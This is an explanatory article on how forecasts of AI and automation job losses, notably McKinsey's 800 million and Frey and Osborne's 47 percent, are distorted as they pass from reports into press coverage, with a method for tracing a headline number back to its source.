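# How forecasts of AI job losses get distorted between reports and public debate

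## What forecasts about AI and jobs measure

In October 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Oak Ridge National Laboratory and several other bodies estimated that AI can technically perform skills worth 11.7 percent of US wages. Their paper, *The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025), states that the index "does not predict job losses, adoption timelines, or net employment effects." The following month, the business magazine Fortune ran Smith's *MIT report* (2025) under the headline that AI "can already replace nearly 12% of the U.S. workforce", though Smith gave the caveat several paragraphs down. MIT's Project Iceberg explains in a list of frequently asked questions, also titled *The Iceberg Index*, that a score of 12 percent refers to a share of wage value, "not 12% of jobs".

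Banks, consultancies, international organisations and academics publish estimates of how AI and automation will affect employment. Journalists, politicians and later reports then repeat one figure from each, the headline number. The modern series of these estimates began in 2013, when Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of automation. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 prompted a second wave. A headline number is distorted when people repeat it with a meaning the source does not support, and the distortion can overstate either job losses or job gains. For example, a count of jobs that AI might alter can be repeated as a count of jobs lost, or a forecast of job growth from all causes as a promise that AI will create work.

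Many distortions come from mistaking one quantity for another. People commonly confuse six quantities, and inferring each from the one before it requires an assumption about how employers, customers or workers will behave.

### Six quantities and the steps between them

Economists who study automation usually treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks, because machines tend to take over some tasks and seldom a whole job. An *exposed task* is one that AI could do or speed up, whatever employers then decide. The most widely cited definition comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which uses O\*NET, a US government database that describes occupations through some 19,000 tasks. The paper counts a task as exposed if a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT), or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes with no loss of quality. About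 15 percent of tasks met that definition with the model alone, and between 47 and 56 percent did with added software. The definition deliberately doesn't distinguish between AI that helps a worker and AI that replaces one.

Other researchers use "exposure" differently. According to *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the ILO, the UN's labour agency, some mean a risk of automation, others a potential to assist workers, and others any potential for change. The scores also depend on who or what does the rating. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) cites a rerun of the 2023 method in which three newer AI models gave average exposures that differed by a factor of up to 3.6.

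Counting exposed jobs requires a threshold for how many of a job's tasks must be exposed before the whole job counts. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that around 80 percent of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19 percent have at least half. Those figures give half weight to tasks that need extra software. Based on human ratings, the share of workers with at least half their tasks exposed is just 3 percent if only the language model itself counts, and up to 49 percent if other generative tools and complementary technologies count fully. The same study can therefore be cited accurately for 3, 19, 49 or 80 percent, depending on the threshold and how it counts tasks that need extra software.

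*Automatable hours* measure how much working time machines could take over. McKinsey Global Institute's *Agents, robots, and us* puts this at about 57 percent of US work hours, 44 percent for software agents and 13 percent for robots. The estimate includes technology that so far works only in a laboratory. To get from exposed jobs to automatable hours, analysts need to know how the working week divides among tasks, and they have to leave out the time in which AI would only assist. They often convert the hours into full-time equivalents, the number of full-time jobs those hours would fill. If AI can take over ten hours a week from each of four people who work forty, that counts as one full-time equivalent, even though all four still have thirty hours of work to do.

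*Workers displaced* are people who lose their jobs because a technology takes over the work. This step needs the most assumptions. On a Goldman Sachs podcast in the summer of 2026, the MIT researcher Neil Thompson described AI's capability as only one of several conditions. Someone must also give the AI the information it needs, which in a doctor's office means access to private records. The finished system must then be worth its cost, and Thompson's laboratory has found that in many cases it might not be. Firms must then adopt it, and large firms do so before small ones. McKinsey Global Institute's researchers note that electricity took more than thirty years to spread, and that in 2023 only about one company in five ran most of its applications in the cloud, a technology widely available since the mid-2000s.

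Even an employer who has adopted the technology can choose between producing the same output with fewer people and producing more with the same people. Productivity gains lower prices, and employment can rise if customers respond by buying much more (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025, *AI and jobs*). The effect also depends on which part of the job is automated. Thompson gives the examples of taxi drivers and proofreaders. Satellite navigation took over the most expert part of taxi driving, knowing the streets, so many more people could do the job and wages fell. Spell-checkers took over the least expert part of proofreading, which left fewer proofreaders on higher pay. McKinsey cites radiology, where employment of radiologists grew by about 3 percent a year between 2017 and 2024 while AI advanced rapidly. These hand-picked cases cannot establish what usually happens, but they do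 show that automatable hours should not be read as a count of jobs lost.

Employers can also cut jobs by leaving vacancies unfilled, which displaces nobody. Official statistics don't isolate the effect of technology either. In *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts American adults who had held a job for at least three years and lost or left it because the workplace closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished the position, whether or not AI was the cause.

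*Net change* is jobs created minus jobs displaced over the same period, and estimating it requires an assumption about new demand and new kinds of work. On the same podcast, Joseph Briggs, who leads Goldman's global economics team, forecast that AI would displace about 9 percent of US workers, or 15 million people, over ten years. He also said that the US economy creates around 30 million jobs every year and destroys 29 million. If creation ran 5 percent faster, it would add 1.5 million jobs a year, enough over a decade to absorb everyone displaced. The arithmetic is right, but it shows only that a small acceleration would suffice, and Briggs treats its timing as the real uncertainty. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu objected that no general law of economics makes job creation keep up. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no academic work that systematically predicts new occupations, so the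 "created" side of a net figure usually rests on thinner evidence than the "displaced" side.

*Unemployment* counts people who are out of work and looking for it at a given moment. It depends on how many people lose jobs each year and how quickly they find new ones, so a country can gain jobs overall while unemployment rises. The figure leaves out some displaced workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people separately if they want a job but have not looked for one in the past four weeks. In its survey of long-tenured displaced workers, 17.0 percent of the men and 14.3 percent of the women had left the labour force by January 2026.

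### An invented example

In an invented example, an economy has 100 million jobs, and 67 million of them have enough tasks exposed to AI to pass a chosen threshold.

| Quantity | Invented figure | A headline that would distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed jobs | 67 million | "AI to wipe out two-thirds of jobs" |
| Automatable hours | 25 million full-time equivalents | "AI to replace 25 million workers" |
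| Workers displaced over ten years | 7 million | "Economy to shrink by 7 million jobs" |
| Jobs created over the same ten years | 8 million | "AI to create 8 million jobs" |
| Net change | gain of 1 million | "No one will lose out to AI" |
| Unemployed at any time through displacement | 0.35 million | "AI to cost just 350,000 jobs" |

If all the automatable hours fall within the exposed jobs, AI could take over about 37 percent of the working time in the average exposed job (25 divided by 67). Over ten years, employers displace workers whose hours equal a little more than a quarter of the automatable total (7 divided by 25, if each displaced worker counts as one full-time equivalent). People still work the other hours because automation costs too much or is not yet available, or employers automate them and use the time saved to produce more. The 8 million new jobs may have nothing to do with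 AI. They could come from an ageing population that needs more nurses, for example.

The last row takes a multiplication, the yearly flow of displaced workers times the average time each spends out of work:

0.7 million a year × 0.5 years = 0.35 million people

This estimate assumes that displacement runs at a steady pace and that everyone affected keeps looking until hired. The result is very sensitive to speed. If the same 7 million displacements happened over two years, there would be 3.5 million a year, and 1.75 million people would be unemployed at any given time if each took half a year to find work. If the increase in jobseekers also doubled the time it takes to find work, unemployment would reach 3.5 million, ten times the original figure, even though the number of displaced jobs would be the same.

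Real forecasts show the same gap between jobs displaced and the rise in unemployment. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Goldman's economists expected AI to displace 6 to 7 percent of jobs over the adoption period and the unemployment rate to rise by around 0.6 percentage points at its peak, or 1 million people. By Briggs's later count of the workforce, 6 to 7 percent is about 10 to 12 million jobs, so a newspaper could print either that figure or the 1 million and quote the bank accurately.

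### Forecasts, scenarios and technical potential

An estimate of *technical potential* describes what existing technology could do. It doesn't predict what will happen by any date, so it can be correct even if no jobs are lost. McKinsey's 57 percent is one such estimate, and McKinsey calls it "not a forecast of job losses". Chopra and colleagues compare their index, another such estimate, to a map of earthquake zones, which shows where the danger is without predicting when an earthquake will happen.

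A *scenario* gives a result that holds only under stated assumptions. McKinsey's researchers calculate that AI-powered agents and robots could generate about $2.9 trillion a year for the US economy by 2030 if adoption proceeds at the speed assumed in their "midpoint" case. They also use an index to rate how much automation could change each of some 6,800 skills by 2030. The median skill scores about 28 in the midpoint case and 51 in the early-adoption case. Quoting any of these figures without its case leaves out the assumption about adoption speed that it depends on.

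A *forecast* is a claim that something will happen by some date, called the horizon, so readers can eventually check it. In practice, the distinction between forecasts and scenarios is often unclear. Goldman's 9 percent is a "baseline forecast", but it assumes that full adoption of AI will raise productivity by 15 percent. If that doesn't happen, there is no reason to expect the 9 percent either.

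Even genuine forecasts may measure different things. Acemoglu told the same podcast to expect limited net job losses within five years, on a scale of less than 2 to 4 percent. Briggs's 9 percent counts jobs displaced over ten years, before any new jobs are added, and Briggs expects no permanent loss of jobs. Acemoglu is therefore more pessimistic about the net change, even though his figure is lower.

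### Where the numbers come from

Task-scoring studies such as *GPTs are GPTs* split occupations into tasks, have people or AI models rate each task, and add up the ratings using the number of workers in each occupation. In employer surveys, firms report how many positions they expect to add or cut by a given year, and forecasters extrapolate from the answers. Economic models apply a relationship estimated from past data to an assumed change in productivity. Goldman's economists multiply their assumed 15 percent productivity gain by the historical ratio of job displacement to technology-driven gains of that kind. They assumed 15 percent both in January, when they estimated displacement at 6 to 7 percent, and in the summer, when they estimated 9 percent, so the difference must come from the ratio or from what they counted as displacement. Individual predictions rest on one person's judgment,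 often with no published calculation. Examples are Acemoglu's 2 to 4 percent and the 2025 warning by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that a significant share of entry-level jobs might disappear.

Studies of the same type can disagree widely even when none of them contains an error. The best-known estimates of the share of jobs at high risk of automation are 47 percent (Frey and Osborne) and 9 percent for the United States, and 14 percent, an average that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published in 2018. Much of the gap comes from what the researchers scored. Frey and Osborne rated whole occupations, so every bookkeeper in the country received the same risk. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage objected that technology automates single tasks, and that a "high-risk" occupation often still includes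 much work that is hard to automate. One bookkeeper may enter figures all day while another spends half the week with clients. In *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (2017), they held everything else constant and found that 38 percent of US jobs were at risk when scored by occupation, but only 9 percent when they allowed for the different tasks that people in the same occupation do.

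## Tracing a headline number to its source, with McKinsey's 800 million as the example

A reader can check a headline number for distortion by comparing a later statement of it with the original, item by item. The claim that robots might take 800 million jobs by 2030 is a good example because the number is genuine. It comes from *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained*, a report released on 29 November 2017 by the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey. Most of the distortion came from people leaving out the context around the number.

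### The procedure

1. Find the first publication. Follow the attributions back to the document in which the people who made the calculation first published it, and note its date and version.
2. Find the exact sentence and the exact table that contain the number, and read their footnotes.
3. Record the unit, the scenario, the base year, the horizon, the geography and the cause.
4. Compare each of these with the later statement.

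Even the report's date can be hard to establish. McKinsey's executive summary is dated December 2017, and a Syracuse University catalogue entry for *Jobs lost, jobs gained* by Manyika, Lund and colleagues (2017) links to a file dated 6 December, a week after the first news stories. McKinsey may have reissued the report during that week, so a mismatch between an early story and today's file may not be the reporter's mistake.

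In the executive summary, McKinsey's researchers put the number of individuals who "could be displaced by automation" at 400 to 800 million, and explain that these are the results for midpoint and fastest adoption. A reader who saw only that sentence could easily take 400 million for the low estimate, but the summary's table of global figures also gives a figure for the slowest adoption, which is 10 million.

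Large reports usually come out in several versions, which don't always agree. A library record for *Jobs lost, jobs gained* lists a 160-page report, an executive summary, a one-page briefing, a podcast and interactive graphics. Where versions differ, the one with the method and the full table is the one to rely on for what the number means. A figure that appears in a press release but not in the report counts as unsupported until the authors show how they got it. If the report contradicts itself, a writer can give both versions or ask the authors.

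The shorter version's wording is still worth recording because it may show where a change began. On the "In Brief" page at the front of its summary, McKinsey writes that 75 to 375 million workers "will need to switch occupational categories". Further in, the researchers write that these workers "may need to". A journalist who printed "will" for that figure could have copied the word accurately from McKinsey.

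Reposts can also make an old forecast look new. One website carries a copy of a November 2017 news story, *Automation threatens 800 million jobs, but technology could still save us*, with "Latest Updates 2026" in the page title. The story opens with the words "A new report predicts". A reader who trusted the page title would date the study nine years too late and conclude that 800 million jobs might be lost within four years.

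Copying can also turn a paraphrase into a quotation. The journalist Steve LeVine summarised the study in Axios as finding that up to 800 million people "will be made jobless by 2030", and Mauldin (2017) reprinted his story in *McKinsey*. GZERO Media's *Robots and "The Rest"* quotes the same sentence as the study's own words, although McKinsey's researchers had written "could be displaced".

An AI summary based on pages like these may also give the date of a copy as the date of the study, or attribute a journalist's wording to the researchers. The summary can help a reader find the original, but nothing in it belongs in the record until the reader has found the same words there.

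### Seven changes to look for

Seven changes account for many of the distortions in this field.

1. *Exposed becomes lost.* The authors count tasks or jobs that AI could alter, and someone later reports them as jobs that will disappear. McKinsey's researchers judged about half of all work activities to be technically automatable, but they also found that such activities make up the whole of fewer than 5 percent of occupations. "Half of all jobs could go" would distort that result.
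2. *Gross becomes net.* The authors estimate displacement, and someone repeats it as a fall in total employment. The reassuring version quotes the jobs created and leaves out the jobs displaced.
3. *Upper bound becomes central estimate.* The words "up to" drop out, or a writer gives only the highest of several scenarios.
4. *"Could" becomes "will".* A result that depends on assumptions turns into a plain prediction.
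5. *The horizon drops out.* It can also slide. On a page dated May 2018, Indiana State University's *Over 30% of All American Jobs to Be Lost to Automation* (2018), the writer expected the losses "within the next 13 years". The phrase was right in November 2017, but by then it pointed to 2031.
6. *All causes become AI.* The authors model every kind of automation, or every source of new jobs, and someone credits AI alone.
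7. *One country becomes the world.* A mild case is Lewis Silkin's *Generative AI and the future of work in America* (2023), in which the law firm summarises a later McKinsey report. The sentence about 30 percent of hours and 12 million changes of occupation doesn't name a country. The title does, but anyone who copied the sentence alone would lose it.

No headline has room for all of this, and leaving something out distorts the study only if the shorter statement would lead a reader to believe the researchers found something they did not.

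### What McKinsey calculated

This is the record for the 800 million:

| Item | What the executive summary gives |
|---|---|
| Unit | Full-time equivalents |
| Scenario | The fastest adoption, with 30 percent of working hours automated |
| Base year | 2016 |
| Horizon | 2030 |
| Geography | 46 countries, with almost 90 percent of world GDP |
| Cause | Automation by robots and by software, including AI |

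The researchers asked which of about 2,000 work activities, in more than 800 occupations, machines could take over. They then modelled how fast employers would adopt the technology, given its cost, local wages, regulation and public acceptance. In McKinsey Global Institute's *How will automation affect jobs, skills, and wages?*, a podcast about the report, co-author Susan Lund says they assumed companies would wait until automation cost no more than the labour it replaced. High-wage countries therefore automate sooner in the model. In the midpoint scenario, automation takes over 9 percent of work in India and 26 percent in Japan by 2030.

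For the world as a whole, the share of hours runs from almost zero to 30 percent, with a midpoint of 15 percent. McKinsey projects a workforce of 2.66 billion in 2030, and the headline figures follow by multiplication:

0.15 × 2.66 billion = 400 million
0.30 × 2.66 billion = 800 million

The results are therefore full-time equivalents, as a footnote confirms. Elsewhere in the summary, the researchers call the same figures "individuals", so the unit was already unclear before journalists reported the figures.

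The figure of 75 to 375 million is a separate estimate of how many people would have to move into a different kind of work. McKinsey sorted occupations into 58 categories and estimated which would shrink after accounting for new demand. The estimate includes a truck driver who has to become a construction worker, but not a nurse who changes speciality. At the midpoint, 75 million people (3 percent of the workforce) would need to make such a move. With the fastest adoption, 375 million (14 percent) would, and with the slowest, fewer than 10 million.

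McKinsey also modelled seven trends that could create demand for labour. In its "trendline" scenario, where current patterns of spending and investment continue, they add 390 to 590 million full-time equivalents by 2030. Rising incomes account for 300 to 365 million, health care for ageing populations for 50 to 85 million, and developing and deploying technology for only 20 to 50 million. A "step-up" scenario adds another 165 to 300 million if governments, businesses and households spend more on areas such as buildings, infrastructure, clean energy and paid childcare. The two scenarios together come to 555 to 890 million.

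Most of this demand has little to do with AI directly, although McKinsey expects automation to contribute some of the income growth by raising productivity. Writing that AI will create 890 million jobs would involve at least three of the seven changes, and would be no more accurate than writing that it will destroy 800 million.

McKinsey's researchers described all of these results as scenarios and wrote that "The intent of this research is not to forecast." Their key finding was that there may be "enough work to maintain full employment to 2030 under most scenarios", but that the transitions will be very challenging. This comes from a web summary, which a Canadian site reproduces as McKinsey Global Institute's *Retraining and reskilling workers in the age of automation*. In the executive summary, they added that job creation can offset automation if there is enough growth, innovation and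 investment, and that some advanced economies will need the additional spending of the step-up scenario.

### How the coverage changed it

Bloomberg ran its story the day the report came out. In *Robots Are Coming for Jobs of as Many as 800 Million Worldwide*, Miller (2017) wrote that 800 million workers "may lose their jobs" by 2030, and that 400 million could be displaced even if robots spread less rapidly. The 400 million figure is McKinsey's midpoint, but Miller presented it as the slow case. Miller also called 800 million "more than a fifth of today's global labor force". McKinsey's 30 percent is a share of its own projected workforce for 2030, so the two percentages are compatible, but a reader who saw both might think one was wrong.

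Fortune published two articles on the McKinsey estimate within twenty minutes of each other. Meyer (2017), in *Robots May Steal As Many As 800 Million Jobs*, wrote that between 400 and 800 million of today's jobs "will be automated by 2030". Smith and Murray (2017), in the newsletter article *The Challenge of Our Times*, wrote more cautiously that the same number of workers "could be displaced". Neither article included the slowest scenario.

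The World Economic Forum, which publishes its own job forecasts, ran an article called *The robots are coming* by Gray, one of its staff writers. Gray wrote that 800 million workers "might lose their jobs because of automation" and called this the McKinsey report's alarming conclusion. Gray gave no date or midpoint estimate for the losses, and mentioned 2030 only once, in a sentence about new kinds of job.

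LeVine's sentence for Axios departs furthest from the original. It changes "could" to "will" and "displaced" to "jobless". Someone who loses a job and finds another the next month has been displaced but need not be jobless in 2030. LeVine also counted "a third of the workforce in the US and Germany" among the jobless, but McKinsey's third refers to people who may need to find work in a new occupation.

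| Story | Upper bound becomes central estimate | "Could" becomes "will" | Horizon drops out | Gross becomes net | New jobs first appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller, Bloomberg | Partly: midpoint given as the slow case | Headline only | No | Headline only | Fifth paragraph |
| Meyer, Fortune | Partly: midpoint given as the minimum | In the text | No | Headline only | Fifth paragraph |
| LeVine, Axios | Yes: only the 800 million | In the text | No | Headline only | Second paragraph |
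| Gray, World Economic Forum | Yes: only the 800 million | Headline only | Yes | Headline only | Near the end |

All four writers also reported the job creation. LeVine wrote in the next paragraph that most economies will eventually replace the lost jobs, and Meyer closed with Lund's remark that there will be "enough jobs for all of us in most scenarios". Gray ended by saying that new jobs would likely offset the losses. Readers would have gotten a fair idea of the balance from the full stories, but not from the headlines alone.

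None of the four reported exposed jobs as lost jobs, named AI as the only cause, or applied one country's figure to the whole world. Salon's *Automation is coming for more jobs than you may realize* (2017), which took its figures from Axios, did name AI as the cause, in a subheading about "the potential effects of artificial intelligence on the workforce". McKinsey's definition of automation also includes robots that do physical work, such as operating machinery and preparing fast food.

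Other outlets misread the range. Workplace Insight's *Up to 800 million jobs will be displaced by automation* (2017) called 400 million "the lower end of the forecast", which is forty times the actual low figure. ImpactAlpha reported that roughly 15 percent of jobs would be lost worldwide, "ranging from almost zero to one-third depending on the country", but McKinsey's range depends on how fast employers adopt the technology. ImpactAlpha's mistake isn't among the seven changes, but recording the scenario in step three would catch it.

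Coverage of the American figures was less accurate. According to the executive summary, between 16 and 54 million US workers may need to change occupational category by 2030, or about 10 percent of the 166 million workforce under midpoint adoption and 32 percent under the fastest. The headline of Paquette's (2017) Washington Post story, *Robots could replace nearly a third of the U.S. workforce by 2030*, kept "could" and the date but used only the highest figure. A story in the Las Vegas Review-Journal included Lund's more hopeful view that automation would create new jobs, provided the workforce could adjust.

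By May 2018, an Indiana State University headline described a third of American jobs as "to be lost". The text below it said nearly 70 million workers would have to find new occupations. Seventy million is 42 percent of McKinsey's projected US workforce, not a third, so the writer had probably combined two different quantities. *Don't Fear the Robots* (2018), a report intended to calm fears of automation, repeated the error. It criticizes hype and then states that, according to McKinsey, one third of American workers "will be displaced".

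### How far the report invited this

McKinsey bears some of the responsibility. Its researchers printed the 800 million in the main table and again in the text. They chose not to highlight the slowest scenario in their charts, explaining that it would have a minimal effect on the workforce, but they did highlight the fastest, which is just as extreme. Because only the top and middle of the range were highlighted, several journalists mistook the middle for the bottom.

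The report's reassuring forecast of new jobs is also less certain than the key finding suggests. Roughly a third of the 555 to 890 million jobs depends on the step-up scenario, which assumes spending that nobody had decided on when McKinsey published. In a note to an interactive chart, McKinsey Global Institute acknowledges that the scenario requires governments and business leaders to "make explicit choices to boost job creation". The scenario also includes 50 to 90 million jobs that would come from paying for childcare, cooking and other work that people now do at home unpaid.

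Subtracting displacement from new demand shows how much depends on those choices:

| Automation scenario | Displaced | Balance on current trends | Balance with step-up spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 400 million | −10 to +190 million | +155 to +490 million |
| Fastest | 800 million | −410 to −210 million | −245 to +90 million |

The bottom row is only a rough guide, because McKinsey modelled the new demand assuming midpoint automation and left out some sources of work, such as spending by people in the new jobs. It also expected another 8 to 9 percent of workers in 2030 to be in occupations that did not yet exist. That share appears to come from a study of the United States, which found that 0.56 percent of new jobs each year are in new occupations. Over fifteen years this comes to 8.4 percent, and McKinsey applied it to the whole world. With these additions the fastest scenario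 might balance too, but a journalist who led with the danger of fast adoption had a basis for it in the report.

The essay *Racing the Machine* finds "serious gaps" in McKinsey's argument, chiefly over the transition. Past technologies spread slowly enough for new jobs to keep pace with the loss of old ones, but they might not keep pace if displacement is faster. Even if the economy reaches full employment in 2030, several bad years could come first. McKinsey's own researchers wrote that full employment depends on most displaced workers finding new work within a year.

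The researchers did, however, take several steps to prevent the misreading. They said they mainly used the midpoint, and they put "jobs gained" in the title. Their podcast opened with the range of 75 to 375 million, and Lund said in it that in most countries the problem would not be a shortage of work. In *Rage against the machine?*, published within ten days of the report, Tyson and Lund (2017) called fears of technological unemployment "misplaced". Michael Chui, another co-author, later told Axios that the challenge was mass redeployment "rather than mass unemployment".

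On balance, McKinsey's presentation largely explains why the upper bound became prominent and why so many writers mistook the midpoint for the minimum. It doesn't explain the phrase "made jobless" or why Gray left out the date, because the summary's sentence about the 800 million includes both "could" and "by 2030".

A corrected headline would use the midpoint, keep the "could" and the date, name automation as the cause and mention the new demand without promising it. The full range can go in the line below:

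**Automation could displace 400 million jobs by 2030, but new demand may make up for them, McKinsey finds**

*Estimates run from 10 million to 800 million full-time jobs, depending on how fast employers adopt the technology*

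## Checking what "at high risk of automation" meant in the 47 percent estimate

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were in occupations at "high risk" of automation, meaning a probability above 0.7 that machines could take over the whole occupation. This is a narrower claim than the phrase "high risk" suggests, which sounds as if each of these jobs will probably disappear.

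### From 70 labels to 47 percent

Frey and Osborne started with the 2010 version of O\*NET, the government database of occupations. They matched it to official employment figures, which gave them 702 occupations covering about 97 percent of US jobs.

They then worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 of these occupations by hand, with a 1 for automatable and a 0 for not. They read O\*NET's description of each job and asked whether "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" could do its tasks, assuming that enough data was available. An occupation got a 1 only if they considered all its tasks automatable, and they labelled only the occupations they felt surest about. *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019) lists 37 occupations labelled 1, including dishwashers, taxi drivers, loan officers and accountants, and 33 labelled 0, including surgeons, judges,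 plumbers and waiters.

To score the remaining 632 occupations, Frey and Osborne used a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. Its inputs were nine O\*NET ratings, which they chose to represent three "bottlenecks", or kinds of work that they expected to stay hard to automate:

- perception and manipulation (finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and work in cramped spaces)
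- creative intelligence (originality, and knowledge of the fine arts)
- social intelligence (social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others).

On the manual dexterity scale, for example, screwing in a light bulb counts as a low level and open-heart surgery as a high one. The classifier combines the nine ratings into a score, *f*, and converts the score into a probability:

P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

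A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and a score of about 0.85 to a probability of 0.7.

Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the 70 labels and comparing its predictions with the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different halves. The classifier averaged 0.894 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The nine ratings predict the researchers' judgments well, but the test didn't check whether those judgments were right. Frey and Osborne acknowledged that nobody can know whether an occupation is automatable until someone has automated it.

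The classifier also rescored the 70 labelled occupations, and it rated waiters' work as automatable where the experts had not. *Automation and the future of work* (Osborne and Frey, 2018) counts this as a success because Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, opened in 2016. But one chain shows only that some restaurants can manage without waiters.

In the last step, Frey and Osborne called every occupation above 0.7 high risk and every occupation below 0.3 low risk, and added up the jobs in each group. The high-risk group had 47 percent of all jobs, the medium group 19 percent and the low-risk group 33 percent. The record for the 47 percent, with the same six items as for McKinsey's 800 million, looks like this:

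| Item | What Frey and Osborne give |
|---|---|
| Unit | Jobs in occupations with a probability above 0.7 of being fully automatable |
| Scenario | None, because the figure estimates technical potential |
| Base year | 2010 |
| Horizon | Unspecified, "perhaps a decade or two" |
| Geography | United States |
| Cause | Computer-controlled equipment, including robots |

### How the cut-off sets the headline

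An occupation just above 0.7 counts in full, and one just below it doesn't count at all. In an invented economy with 100 workers and five occupations, the effect looks like this:

| Occupation | Workers | Probability of being automatable |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.97 |
| B | 15 | 0.88 |
| C | 12 | 0.72 |
| D | 18 | 0.55 |
| E | 35 | 0.05 |

With a cut-off of 0.7, occupations A, B and C are at high risk, and the headline number is 47 percent. A cut-off of 0.5 adds D and raises the number to 65 percent, while a cut-off of 0.9 leaves only A and lowers it to 20 percent. If C had scored 0.69 instead of 0.72, the original headline number would have been 35 percent, even though the economy would be almost the same.

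Coelli and Borland did the same with Frey and Osborne's actual probabilities. They found 64 percent of workers above a cut-off of 0.5, 48 percent above 0.7 (one percentage point more than the published figure) and 31 percent above 0.9. They call any choice of cut-off arbitrary, and choosing 0.7 greatly affected the estimate.

### What Frey and Osborne said about timing

Frey and Osborne describe the high-risk occupations as "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". Under the heading "Limitations", they write: "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They explain that the pace will also depend on wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance, none of which they modelled. They considered only jobs that existed in 2010, so the 47 percent estimate does not account for new ones.

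Frey and Osborne are bolder in other passages. They suggest reading the probabilities as "a rough timeline", in which high-probability occupations are "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". They describe a first wave of automation that replaces most workers in transport, logistics and office support, followed by a slowdown until engineers overcome the bottlenecks.

However, someone could be 95 percent sure that machines will eventually be able to do a job and still have no idea when. Coelli and Borland also doubt that we can learn anything about the future from the two waves. The waves appear because the probabilities bunch together near 0 and 1, which they think is much more likely to be a side effect of using this type of model with labels that split almost evenly.

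In a clarification published in April 2018, Osborne and Frey wrote that their study "wasn't even a prediction" and "said nothing about the pace" of automation. The 47 percent figure showed how much work was automatable "from a technological capabilities point of view", and they had not meant to suggest an "employment apocalypse". As a comparison, they cited farming, which employed over 40 percent of the workforce in 1900 and now employs less than 2 percent.

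The clarification is right that the 47 percent is an estimate of technical potential. It is less convincing about the pace, because the 2013 paper includes the words "relatively soon" and a rough timeline. The farming comparison shows that a large technical potential need not cause a sudden collapse, but most of those farm jobs did eventually disappear.

### Why the OECD studies found 9 and 14 percent

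Two later studies published by the OECD started from Frey and Osborne's work and reached much lower figures. Both used the Survey of Adult Skills, in which individual workers report what they do in their jobs, so two people with the same job title can get different scores.

Arntz and colleagues assigned Frey and Osborne's probabilities to the Americans in the survey. The survey gave only broad occupational groups, so each person received several possible probabilities. They estimated how these related to people's tasks and other characteristics, gave more weight to the probabilities that fitted best, and repeated the process until the weights stopped changing. This gave them a formula for scoring each worker. Only 9 percent of American workers scored 70 percent or higher. The average across 21 countries was also 9 percent, with national figures from 6 percent in Korea to 12 percent in Austria.

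Arntz and colleagues attribute the difference to work that involves other people. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98 percent probability of automation, but only 24 percent of these clerks can do their job without group work or face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople, the probability was 92 percent, and only 4 percent can work without either. The retail example may point to a different problem, though. If 96 percent of salespeople deal with others, they differ little in this respect, and the score for the whole occupation is probably too high.

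Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018), in *Automation, skills use and training*, covered 32 countries and stayed closer to the original method. They built on the experts' assessment of the labelled occupations and looked for the same bottlenecks in the survey. They used the Canadian part of the survey because it classifies occupations in more detail (Quintini 2019, conference slides with the same title). Nedelkoska and Quintini found that 14 percent of jobs had a probability of automation above 70 percent.

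The share of jobs counted as at risk also depends on the cut-off. IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018) gave one study's result as 14 percent of jobs, or over 66 million, counting only those with a probability of automation above 70 percent. The Economist covered the same study under the headline *A study finds nearly half of jobs are vulnerable to automation*. Its writer had added the 32 percent of jobs with a probability between 50 and 70 percent, which made 46 percent, or 210 million jobs.

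Both articles give the study's figures accurately. But the OECD's "nearly half" and Frey and Osborne's 47 percent use different cut-offs, so their similarity doesn't show that the studies agree. At a cut-off of 0.5, the OECD figure is 46 percent and Frey and Osborne's is 64 percent; at 0.7, they are 14 and 47 percent. The gap looks much smaller at the lower cut-off, though the studies also cover different countries.

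### Frey and Osborne's reply

Osborne and Frey acknowledged in 2018, as they had in 2013, that their method ignored differences between people in the same occupation. They doubted that these differences could explain such a large gap, since one taxi driver or cashier does much the same work as another. They also expected employers to simplify tasks to use new machines. In 1900, farm labourers' work varied somewhat with soil and weather, but nearly all farms in rich countries ended up with tractors.

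Osborne and Frey also objected to the 9 percent estimate because Arntz and colleagues' formula includes the worker's sex, education and income. Under that formula, an accountant with a doctorate in sociology would appear safer from automation than a colleague without one. "Yet why should automation discriminate on the basis of worker characteristics?" they asked. This is a fair criticism of those variables, but Osborne and Frey went too far in denying that the study was task-based, because most of its variables describe tasks.

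Nedelkoska and Quintini left such personal characteristics out, so Osborne and Frey raised two other objections. They said that Nedelkoska and Quintini had not shown how risk varied within each occupation, and that their simpler model was worse at predicting the experts' labels. The second objection counts against the model only if those labels are right.

Coelli and Borland, who criticise Frey and Osborne on many other points, agree with them that differences within occupations probably don't explain the 9 percent. They attribute the figure to the survey, which sorted workers into just 39 broad groups and asked about a limited set of tasks. Suppose half the people in one group work in occupations with an automation probability of 0.95, and the other half in occupations with a probability of 0.05. Scoring by occupation puts half the group at high risk. If the survey questions can't distinguish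 the two halves, the formula gives everyone a probability of about 0.5, which puts nobody at high risk.

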